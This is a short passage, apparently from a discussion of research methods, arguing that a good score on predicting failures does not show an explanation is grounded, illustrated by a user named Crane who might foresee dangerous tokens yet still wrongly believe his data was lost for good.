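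A good score wouldn't prove that the explanation is grounded, since an outsider's explanation can help almost as much. A user who can predict the next failure may also still misunderstand the last one. Crane might have predicted perfectly which tokens were dangerous and still believed that his data was gone for good, so the researchers should also ask users what was lost and whether anyone can recover it.
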